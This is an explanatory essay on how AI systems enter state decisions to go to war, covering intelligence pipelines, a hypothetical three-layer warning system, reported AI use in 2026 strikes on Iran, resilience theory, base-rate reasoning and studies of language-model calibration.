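# Resilience in AI-supported decisions to use military force

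## How does AI enter a decision to resort to force?

A state resorts to force when it begins or enters an armed conflict. The United Nations Charter prohibits this, with narrow exceptions such as self-defence. International humanitarian law separately governs how the state then fights. Most debate about military artificial intelligence (AI) concerns its use in the fighting, such as in autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets. Governments also use AI in the intelligence, warning and planning work that comes before a war, and an error there could help to start one. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe turning attention to this earlier stage as a move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

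Resilience here means the ability of the whole decision process, including its people and procedures, to keep reaching justified decisions when part of it fails. The failure is usually a wrong machine output presented with high confidence. Following a single decision from start to finish helps show where such an output could do harm.

### The steps of the decision

Suppose that a neighbouring state moves armoured units towards a shared border during a dispute. Officials in the capital rely on satellites, radars and listening posts to detect the tanks, and these collect far more data than people can look through. At the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, software already searches the images for objects and, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time (GEOINT is short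 for geospatial intelligence). The agency expects the data reaching its analysts to nearly triple. Errors at this step mostly affect what analysts look at. If the software misses the tank columns, an analyst may never open that image.

Analysts then combine the imagery with intercepts, agents' reports and diplomatic cables, and write an assessment of what the neighbour is doing and why. The reason is harder to establish, because an exercise, a bluff and an invasion can look the same in their first week. AI can sort and summarise the material and draft the assessment.

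A threat warning goes further by predicting that an attack is likely soon. Erskine and Miller cite accounts that Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, and Silicon Valley contractors who worked with US special forces each tested the use of AI to anticipate an adversary's attacks.

Meanwhile military planners prepare options, from reinforcing the border to striking first. Software can estimate losses, simulate the neighbour's reaction and rank the plans. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates outputs that describe from outputs that predict or prescribe. In its example, a descriptive output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another output gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The ICRC advises particular caution about prediction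 and prescription. That caution makes sense because the second output contains a judgement about intent and a plan of action as well as a fact about the vehicle.

Government lawyers have to advise whether the facts would justify force, which often depends on whether an attack has happened or is imminent. If they take "attack imminent" from the warning as an established fact, any error in the warning carries over into their advice. A language model could find precedents and draft the opinion. The nearest reported practice comes from wartime. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that software from Palantir, a US data-analytics company, uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The ICRC insists that people must make such legal determinations, because they are responsible for them and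 can't transfer that responsibility to a program. It is writing about the conduct of war, but its reason applies at least as well to starting one. Other states and a government's own citizens also expect it to justify a war, and Erskine and Miller point out that a government may be unable to explain its decision fully if the decision rested on outputs that nobody can trace.

The chain ends with a president, a prime minister or a cabinet, who may have only a short brief and little time. AI can shape that brief even if the leaders don't use AI themselves. The NGA has begun to mark some of its products for this reason. Breaking Defense reported that its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" now surrounds every AI-generated product, and that "no human hands" take part in sending such products out. According to ExecutiveGov,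 he added that the president, the defence secretary and the combatant commanders need to understand the label. A label on an image product is useful, but it may be lost when an analyst incorporates the content into a longer assessment.

So far each step has had its own staff. The ICRC warns that a complex system could merge several steps into one output, so that a person could only approve or reject a finished plan.

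### Decision support and automated self-defence

The border example involves only decision-support systems, which give people assessments, predictions or recommendations and leave the decision to them. In automated self-defence, by contrast, a government authorises a system in advance to respond to an apparent attack without a further human decision. Erskine and Miller give two examples, software that responds to a cyberattack by itself and autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate although nobody intended it. They also mention a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which an underwater vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a warning.

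Decision support and automated self-defence differ in when people exercise judgement. With decision support, someone can still compare the output with the day's events and decide not to believe it. With automated self-defence, people make all their judgements beforehand, when they write the conditions for a response, so any safeguard has to be in place by then. Assaad and Williams (2026) argue in *Technology and tactics* that handing the decision to a machine is itself a human decision, for which people remain liable.

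In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it can blur. A leader with four minutes to respond and a single recommendation on the screen formally has decision support, but may have little room to do anything except agree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, makes disagreement even less likely. Several governments have pledged to keep a human in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but these pledges do not specify how much of what that human reads can come from a machine.

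### What the models compute

Traditional decision-support software follows rules that programmers wrote. The same input always gives the same output, and a user can find out why. A machine-learning model is instead a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples.

A model can learn to recognise missile launches in infrared images through supervised learning. People first label past images "launch" or "no launch". The model assigns each image a probability of showing a launch, and a formula called the loss function scores how far that probability is from the label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal values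 to reduce the average loss. The trained model's output for a new image measures how closely that image resembles those labelled "launch", but does not establish whether a launch took place.

Unsupervised learning uses unlabelled data. The computer groups similar items and can pick out those that fit no group. A person then has to work out what, if anything, these outliers mean.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text. It computes which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The next word in the training text serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label the data, and the model can learn from enormous quantities of writing. Developers then refine it for particular tasks with smaller datasets and human feedback. Erskine and Miller stress that these systems produce probable text and don't seek the truth.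 They write that the systems "always make things up" and that the result sometimes matches reality. That is a strong way to put it, since refined models are right about a great many things, and an analyst can connect them to documents and check their answers against those sources. But a false sentence from a language model can read as smoothly as a true one, so readers can't tell them apart by the prose alone.

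### An imagined three-layer system

No government has published the design of an AI system for deciding on war, so Assaad and Williams invented one based on real cases. The problem of faint and lost signals comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The machine that reports a first strike comes from the Petrov incident of 1983, when a Soviet officer judged a missile warning to be false. They also modelled their system on Lavender, a tool that the Israeli military has used to identify targets in Gaza. Lavender drew on data that people had annotated in civilian settings.

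Their system has three layers:

- *Detection models* process data from widely scattered sensors and look for departures from peacetime activity, such as missile launches, weapons fire or heavier traffic on strategic routes. They come from supervised learning.
- *Outlier models* search intelligence streams, media reports, policy briefs and transcripts of communications for items that don't fit the usual pattern. They come from unsupervised learning.
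- *Strategy models* suggest how to use force effectively. They draw on geographic data, on information about military resources and on the movements of key adversary figures, and the data on those movements come from civilian sources, presumably in peacetime.

The connections between the layers matter as much as the layers. Detection and outlier models together feed a threat analysis, which goes to both the leader and the strategy models. The strategy models' suggestions also go to the leader, who has human advisers too and is free to ignore the system.

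In the border case, the detection models register heavy rail traffic near the frontier, and the outlier models flag an unusual phrase in the neighbour's state media. The threat analysis combines these signals into an assessment that the neighbour is preparing to attack, and the strategy models propose a strike on the assembly areas. The leader receives an assessment and a plan that are consistent with each other, but they would be just as consistent if the trains were carrying grain, because the strategy models based the plan on the assessment.

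The strategy models also have a problem: they learned how the adversary's commanders move in peacetime, but the leader consults them in a crisis, when those commanders may behave differently. Assaad and Williams add that nobody can fully test the system for this beforehand, since the realistic test is the crisis itself. The example is hypothetical and proves nothing about any existing system, but it is specific enough to help readers assess which of these errors a proposed safeguard would catch.

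### Actual use by late 2026

In an article published on 27 January 2026, Assaad and Williams wrote that they knew of no AI decision-support system in use for decisions on the resort to force, except indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran in an operation that relied heavily on AI, which raises the question of whether the article's statement still holds.

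Officials have confirmed a good deal about the use of AI in intelligence. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, describing the report as written with no human involvement. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that he said won't do analysts' thinking for them but will help draft key judgments. This distinction is odd, since key judgments are the conclusions of an assessment and the part a busy leader is most likely to read. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging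 tech" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

Some of this work reaches senior officials. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that the NGA products read at Cabinet level had become more timely and relevant over the year. He was referring to those products in general, not only the ones made with AI.

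Officials have also confirmed, in vaguer terms, that the armed forces use AI. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), citing Whitworth, reported that the Maven system, which began as software for analysing imagery, had 20,000 active users across all US services and combatant commands by May 2025. Less than two weeks into the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to let leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

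Press reports give more detail but are less authoritative. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios during the strikes on Iran. The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) repeats this report and says that the model also played a part in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It criticises the lack of any disclosure about what those uses mean in practice. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that Maven, which incorporated Claude, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets.

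All of this concerns how to strike. Whether to strike is a separate but closely linked decision. Planners must have prepared much of a 1,000-target opening strike before the president gave the order, so AI output very probably informed the military options presented to him. This is an inference, and it doesn't imply that any software forecast how the war would go. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that the targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that they don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. *Війна з Іраном могла початися через "психоз" ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site ITnews, offers no evidence for the hypothesis it repeats, that flattering AI simulations predicted a quick collapse of the regime in Tehran and so encouraged the attack.

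Company claims deserve the least weight. Erskine and Miller collect several. Palantir promised that Claude would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses" for US agencies. Scale AI promoted a version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. Anduril, a weapons maker in partnership with OpenAI, promised faster and more accurate decisions under pressure. Erskine and Miller conclude from these claims, and from the wider competition between states, that direct use of AI in decisions on war is "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that this forecast remains speculative. The announcements show that firms want to sell AI for this purpose, but not that a government has bought it for that use.

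Assaad and Williams's statement therefore still holds, though it is closer to being false than it was in January. Officials have confirmed indirect use, and it is growing. None of the officials quoted above has said that an AI system advised a leader on whether to go to war, but governments keep such deliberations secret, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### False confidence and brittleness

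Indirect use is enough to raise two problems, false confidence and brittleness. False confidence is more certainty in an assessment than the evidence supports, whether in a machine's output or in the mind of its reader. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes one way this can arise, in which analysts give AI-generated assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. Brittleness is a sudden loss of performance when conditions fall outside the range a system was built or trained for. For example, a model of an adversary's peacetime habits may fail when the adversary is preparing for war.

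## What does it mean for such a decision process to be resilient?

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness. Others use the word for subjects as different as soldiers' mental health and power lines. According to *The role of science in resilience planning for military-civilian domains* (2024), the United Nations terminology database has 129 English entries for "resilience", and the US government has at least eight formal definitions. NATO defines it as the ability "to continue to perform specified functions during and after an attack or an incident".

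NATO's definition leaves open which functions to specify, and that choice matters a great deal for a decision on war. If the function is to deliver a threat warning and a list of strike options within ten minutes, software that keeps delivering false warnings on time throughout a cyberattack counts as resilient.

### What the process has to preserve

It is better to define the function of the process as reaching a justified decision. A decision is justified if the evidence available at the time supports it, the law permits it, and the people with authority to make it can explain their reasons. A justified decision can still turn out badly, for example when a government has good grounds to expect an invasion that its neighbour then calls off. A government that believes every rumour will sometimes be right by chance, but that doesn't make its decisions justified.

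The process must be able to reach a decision not to use force. In the system Assaad and Williams imagined, the strategy models suggest ways to use force, but no layer produces arguments for waiting. A cabinet that rejects today's strike plan may get a revised one tomorrow and another the day after. If officials treat the decision as still open after each refusal, the process is biased towards force even when every assessment in it is sound. One remedy is to record "no, on this evidence" as a complete decision, with the reasons for it and what would change it.

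### Woods's four senses of resilience

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts the technical uses of "resilience" into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. The differences between them are clear in the border case if the trains that set off the warning are in fact carrying grain.

Rebound is recovery from a shock and a return to normal. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down the detection models for six hours. A process that rebounds well restores them, runs the missed images through them and identifies for analysts which assessments had a gap. Rebound is fairly easy to measure, for instance by the time between disruption, detection, response and recovery, but it is of limited use once force is involved. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article,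 contrasts a data centre behind secure borders, which can usually restore what it lost from a backup, with a frontline unit, which may suffer damage that no software patch can repair. The limit is even clearer with an order to strike the neighbour's assembly areas. The state can fix its software the next morning but can't undo the strike, so the process has to recover before the order is given.

Robustness is the ability to keep working under disturbances that the designers foresaw. Designers who expect cloud, jamming and inflatable decoy tanks can train the detection models on all three and add radar for cloudy days. This is worth doing because most disturbances are ordinary. But Woods cites work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who found that optimising a system for the disturbances in its design makes it more fragile to others. The designers of the border system, for example, did not foresee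 a year in which a collapsed bridge sends the whole grain harvest along the frontier line.

Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods compares the conditions a system can handle to an envelope whose boundaries move as the world changes. An analyst in the border case might notice that the trains don't stop near the tanks. The process stretches if she can get another satellite pass that afternoon, ask a transport economist about the harvest and have the planners set the strike option aside in the meantime. It also needs to stretch when the outlier models rate a real threat as normal, such as an invasion that begins with soldiers dressed as railway workers.

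How well a decision process can adapt to new events depends on its spare capacity. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system saturated when current events have used up its capacity to respond to new ones. If four analysts can each check three alerts a day, the twelfth alert saturates them and the thirteenth goes to the cabinet unchecked. A ministry can calculate this limit before a crisis, which makes saturation one of the more practical ideas in the theory.

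Woods describes three ways in which the ability to stretch breaks down, and the border case could show all of them:

- *Decompensation*: alerts arrive faster than people can deal with them, and each response comes too late for the situation that prompted it.
- *Working at cross-purposes*: planners move reserves forward to save time while diplomats assure the neighbour that nobody is mobilising. Both groups are doing their jobs well, and the neighbour sees a lie.
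- *Getting stuck in outdated approaches*: analysts keep using a model of the neighbour's peacetime habits after evidence has built up against it. Woods's own example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, before which managers under pressure to keep flying discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

He adds that people tend to overestimate how much a system can handle and to be too sure of their estimates. A government can therefore be too confident in its decision process as well as in a particular warning.

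A process with sustained adaptability keeps renewing its ability to cope as conditions change over years rather than days. In that time, the neighbour may build new railways and learn what the software looks for, the supplier may replace the model, and the analysts who remember how to work without the software may retire. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, names four things that help. Staff need the initiative to depart from a plan that no longer fits, and units need to help each other even when this slows their own work. The organisation also needs first-hand experience of surprises, and it needs to study both the disasters and the surprises that people handled well.

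His evidence consists of case studies from emergency rooms, space mission control and companies that run large web services. Web services fail often, so their engineers get plenty of practice. A government may face only one serious war scare in a decade, so it is unclear whether the same habits can form there.

Initiative also needs a limit in decisions on war. People should be free to improvise when questioning and checking, but not when using force. Woods warns that managers tend to respond to a surprise by demanding stricter obedience to procedure, which weakens the initiative needed to handle the next one. That seems right for a duty officer who reports an alert as probably false, as Petrov did in 1983, but the same principle is dangerous for a commander who wants to fire on his own judgement.

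A state can't simply increase all four kinds of resilience, because strengthening one can weaken another. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of composite power poles, which withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace after they break. Similarly, a tightly integrated warning system may cope better with a missing sensor but be harder to take apart when someone doubts its output.

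### Reliability, safety and security

Engineers call a component reliable if it does what its specification requires for a stated time under stated conditions. The detection models could run for ten years without a fault and label 99% of peacetime images correctly, but a crisis changes the conditions. Woods points out in a presentation hosted by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) that a system can be both reliable and brittle.

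Assaad and Williams follow the engineer Nancy Leveson in defining safety as "the freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes", and they count an unnecessary resort to force as one of those outcomes. Safety in this sense depends on outcomes, so a state with a poor decision process may still be safe for decades if its neighbours are peaceful. A process that could never recommend force would rule out needless wars but leave the state open to attack, which is also undesirable.

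Security measures keep intruders out. *Making cyber security more resilient* (Dunn Cavelty, Eriksen and Scharte, 2023) describes cyber resilience as a companion to security that limits the damage of successful attacks and keeps important services going. A decision process can also go wrong without an intruder. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, includes accidental and unexpected adversity as well as malicious adversity. The grain trains are an accident that a security audit of the software would not detect.

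Dunn Cavelty and colleagues also complain that resilience is a vague concept, hard to implement and notoriously difficult to measure. This criticism is fair, but it applies less when someone names the failure that a process is supposed to survive, such as a confident warning based on harvest traffic.

### Why the model is too small a unit

Testing the AI model alone can make the decision process seem more or less resilient than it is. For example, the model may correctly give a 60% probability of attack, but an analyst writes "attack likely", an aide shortens the brief to "attack imminent", and the cabinet acts on an error that didn't come from the model. Or the model may wrongly give 95%, but the analyst who noticed that the trains don't stop prevents any harm.

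Amir and Kant (2018), in *Sociotechnical Resilience*, identify three constituents of resilience in such mixtures of people and technology: informational relations, sociomaterial structures and anticipatory practices. In the border case, informational relations would include whether the label "machine-generated" is kept all the way from the image to the cabinet brief. A sociomaterial structure might be a desk where the analyst sees the raw image beside the alert. Exercises and prepared fallbacks are anticipatory practices. Assaad and Williams use the same framework when they define their imagined system as the software, the decision maker and the organisation together.

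*Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) describes how an error could spread inside that boundary. Software classifies ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement, the classification appears on shared dashboards, and officers at several levels of command start from it before anyone has explored another interpretation. Vuletić proposes this from theory and has no data on how often it happens. It is plausible, though, and testing the software alone would not reveal it.

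Amir and Kant particularly emphasise transformability, the ability to change from one form to another after a shock. In *Modeling a Simulation for Sociotechnical Resilience*, Tantri and Amir (2019) later simulated an unprepared, random recovery and one in which reports helped a command centre choose its next steps. Their results suggest that an organisation benefits from being able to rearrange itself, but this is modest evidence for transformability because the simulation builds on the same theory. Transformation also has a limit in a war decision. The process may drop an AI layer, bring in other analysts or move to another building, but the question of who has the authority to order force should not be left to improvisation.

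### How likely must an attack be?

A leader who receives a probability still has to decide whether it is high enough. Elementary decision theory gives a starting point. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, and suppose that the leader can only use force or hold back. Needless force costs *F*, compared with having held back. Failing to answer a real attack costs *M*, compared with having answered it. Then:

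- expected loss from acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*
- expected loss from holding back = *p* × *M*

Acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and so

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a large country can absorb a first blow and still defend itself. A needless war would do it 90 units of harm, and responding late to a real attack would add 30, so the threshold is 90/(90 + 30), or 75%. For a small country whose whole air force sits on two runways near the border, a needless war would also do 90 units of harm, but a missed attack would do 270. Its threshold is therefore lower, at 90/(90 + 270), or 25%.

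Suppose next that the software reports an 85% probability of attack when the evidence supports only 60%. In the large country, 85% is above the threshold and 60% is below it, so the error changes the decision from holding back to using force. At 60%, using force has an expected loss of 0.4 × 90 = 36 and holding back has one of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the error doubles the expected loss. In the small country, both probabilities are above the 25% threshold, so force has the lower expected loss either way. An overconfident estimate causes harm when the threshold lies between the reported probability and the one the evidence supports.

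The formula also suggests a safeguard that doesn't involve AI. If the small country disperses its aircraft and builds shelters, *M* falls and the threshold rises, so its leaders can reasonably doubt a warning for longer.

The formula leaves out a great deal. Lower expected loss is not a legal ground for war, and few lawyers would call an attack imminent because its probability had reached 26%. Among well-calibrated warnings just above 25%, almost three in four are false, so a government that used force on every such warning would start far more needless wars than it would answer attacks. Leaders also usually have more than two options. They can raise the alert level, telephone the neighbour or wait for the next satellite pass. Some of these steps change *p*, since the neighbour may see a raised alert level as a threat. *F* and *M* also depend on whose losses count. A leader who ignores deaths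 across the border will use a smaller *F* and so resort to force at a lower probability of attack.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear commanders have faced a related problem since the early Cold War. *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Feaver, calls it the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order a strike, and never to go off or be used without that order. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. Locks that need a code from the capital make unauthorised use harder, but an enemy who destroys the capital may also leave the weapons locked. Giving field commanders the codes in advance avoids this but makes unauthorised use easier again.

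*M* and *F* in the threshold formula roughly correspond to the "always" and "never" sides of the dilemma, respectively. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases needless uses of force, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better information.

Decision support adds a case that Feaver's "never" does not cover. If a president believes a false warning and gives a valid order, the use of force is authorised but needless. Locks and codes that guard against unauthorised use cannot prevent this, even when they work as intended. Protection has to come earlier, in the assessment that reaches the president.

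### Do more safeguards make a process safer?

Organisation theorists have argued about this for forty years. The sociologist Charles Perrow began the dispute with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned and whose steps follow each other so quickly that people have little time to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure causes them, however competent the staff. Perrow thought society should give up some of these systems, including nuclear weapons.

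A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, among them air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. These organisations do dangerous work at speed, yet have remarkably few disasters. The group credited leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, constant training, and authority for junior staff to act on what they see. This explanation is known as high reliability theory. On a carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can halt landings, which is a useful kind of initiative because it is a power to stop an action.

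Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or accidental nuclear war. If high reliability theory were right, the archives should have shown few serious close calls and an organisation that learned from them. Sagan found many serious close calls, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, around a bomber crash in Greenland in 1968 and in later false warnings of attack. He also found that units sometimes hid or played down their mistakes to avoid blame. He concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, and added that backups had caused some of the danger.

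La Porte objected that his group had set out to explain how some organisations perform so well, and had never claimed that they could avoid every accident. A deeper difficulty with the test is that a close call caught in time is evidence both of danger and that something in the process worked. Perrow's theory is hard to refute too, because it predicts an eventual accident without saying when. Sagan's archives are still strong evidence against judging a warning process by its clean record, because for decades that record hid the close calls.

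The theories have different implications for adding a safeguard. Suppose the defence ministry adds a second AI model to check the first one's threat analysis. High reliability theory predicts that the second model will catch errors if it is independent and staff practise handling disagreements between the two. Perrow's theory predicts new problems. The models may share training data and fail together, analysts may check less because they rely on the software to do it, and leaders may feel safe enough to leave themselves less time to decide. On this view, the ministry would do better to remove a connection, for example by no longer feeding the threat analysis straight into the strategy models.

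Safeguards that create slack are useful under both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory. If dispersed aircraft give the cabinet six hours to decide instead of ten minutes, the extra time helps under Perrow's theory because it loosens the link between warning and response, and under high reliability theory because it gives a junior analyst more chance to mention the grain.

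## Why can an algorithmic assessment look more certain than it is?

In the last example, the large country's decision shifted towards force because the reported figure was 85%, when the evidence supported only 60%. Such a gap can arise without sabotage. Attacks are so rare that even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms, and a model's stated probabilities may not match how often it is right. People can also count one report several times, or leave out doubts when they shorten an assessment for the cabinet.

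### Rare attacks and good alarms

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour per thousand, or about once every six weeks. Suppose also that the prior probability of an attack, meaning its probability before the alarm, is one in a million for any given hour, or a little under 1% a year. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 0.1%, though it is easy to assume it is 99%.

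To see why, imagine a billion such hours. Attacks occur in 1,000 of them, and the system detects 990. The other 999,999,000 hours produce about 1,000,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that will be useful again below:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

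The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an attack is happening, divided by the probability of seeing it if no attack is happening. Here it is 0.99/0.001 = 990. The odds of an attack were 1 to 999,999 before the alarm, so they are about 1 to 1,010 after it. The alarm has made an attack almost a thousand times more likely, but an attack is still very improbable. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly change that probability, while cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 hours would raise it to about 9%.

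A model's training can hide all this. Because real launches are scarce, developers may train a detection model on equal numbers of "launch" and "no launch" images. The model then calculates probabilities as if launches happened half the time, so it would display 99.9% for evidence as strong as this alarm. An engineer can correct the figure with Bayes' rule, but only if someone supplies a realistic prior.

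Alarms should still be taken seriously. If the neighbour has massed tanks and broken off talks, the prior might be 1%, and the same alarm then means a 91% chance of attack. The assessment depends heavily on the prior, which is hard to estimate from history. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that there may be only hundreds of past examples of an event such as an uprising, compared with vastly more weather records. It suggests that instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", software could report that unrest followed in 90% of the past cases with the same indicators. A reader can then ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

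### Poor calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single 80% warning that turns out to be false doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong to say 80%.

Researchers use two common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

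Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is zero. A warning that gives a 90% chance of attack scores 0.01 if the attack comes and 0.81 if it doesn't, which penalizes confident errors heavily. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Analysts calculate expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting forecasts into bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%. For each bin, they find the gap between the average stated probability and the share of forecasts that came true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. An ECE of 0.12 means stated probabilities are off by 12 percentage points on average.

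A useless warning system can score well on both ECE and the Brier score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can get an ECE of zero by attaching the same confidence to every answer, if that confidence equals its overall accuracy. Its confidence would then be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Rare events make the problem worse. If attacks happen in one hour per million, a program that never predicts an attack has a near-perfect Brier score of 0.000001. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model's score with that of a forecast that uses only the base rate.

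Language models have several kinds of confidence, which can differ from one another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model computes for its sequence of words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Users mostly rely on the last two. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" is itself generated text, so an analyst has to check separately whether the model is right about 90% of the time when it says this.

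ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Some were about physical puzzles, arithmetic or the exact wording of famous books. Others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than honest guessing. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but a newer model was not always better than an older one. The test is small and has little to do with military intelligence. It does show that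 good calibration is possible, and that a buyer can't infer it from a model's accuracy or release date.

Forecasts of real events are closer to a threat warning. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, all settled after the models' training data ended. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. The higher figures are doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, even though 60% of the questions resolved to "no" and it answered 65% of the questions correctly. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer, and the calculation would then have treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". This confusion has less effect on the error rate among answers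 with more than 90% confidence, which ranged from 15% to 32% across the five models. A calibrated forecaster would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

Other results are more favourable. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), which also used forecasting questions, found GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 well calibrated on geopolitics and politics, while some other models did worse on entertainment and technology.

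Calibration measured on one subject is weak evidence of calibration on another. Even a calibration score for geopolitics comes mostly from questions that prediction market operators thought worth listing, and these seldom include surprise attacks.

A model may also fail to act on the doubt it expresses. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on exam-style questions. The models' stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, since the stakes don't change the probability that an answer is right. But the models kept answering even when the penalty made it better to abstain. A ministry can't assume that software will hold back an uncertain warning, even when acting on it could start a needless war.

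Words express probability less precisely than numbers do. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results in which the median reader took "likely" to mean 70% and "highly likely" to mean 90%, with a spread of about ten points around each. The large country's threshold for force was 75%, so adding "highly" could change the decision. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank such expressions in the same order as people do, but that the numbers they assign to "possible" vary more than those for any other word. A report that an attack is "possible" also gives little information, because that is true on almost any day.

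### One report counted three times

Suppose that the prior probability of an attack is 1%, and a report of heavy rail traffic arrives with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. Two more reports with the same ratio arrive. If all three are independent, the odds become

(1 × 10 × 10 × 10) : 99 = 1,000 : 99,

or about 91%. If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, the answer is still 9%. A copy is certain to match its original whether or not an attack is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should change nothing.

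Partial overlap is harder to handle. A second analyst who examines the same satellite image may catch a misreading by the first, but can't discover that the trains carry grain if the image doesn't show it. Her agreement might justify a ratio of 2, which would bring the probability to about 17%. That ratio is a matter of judgement, but software that multiplies the ratios as if the reports were independent gives her report full weight without anyone noticing that a judgement was involved.

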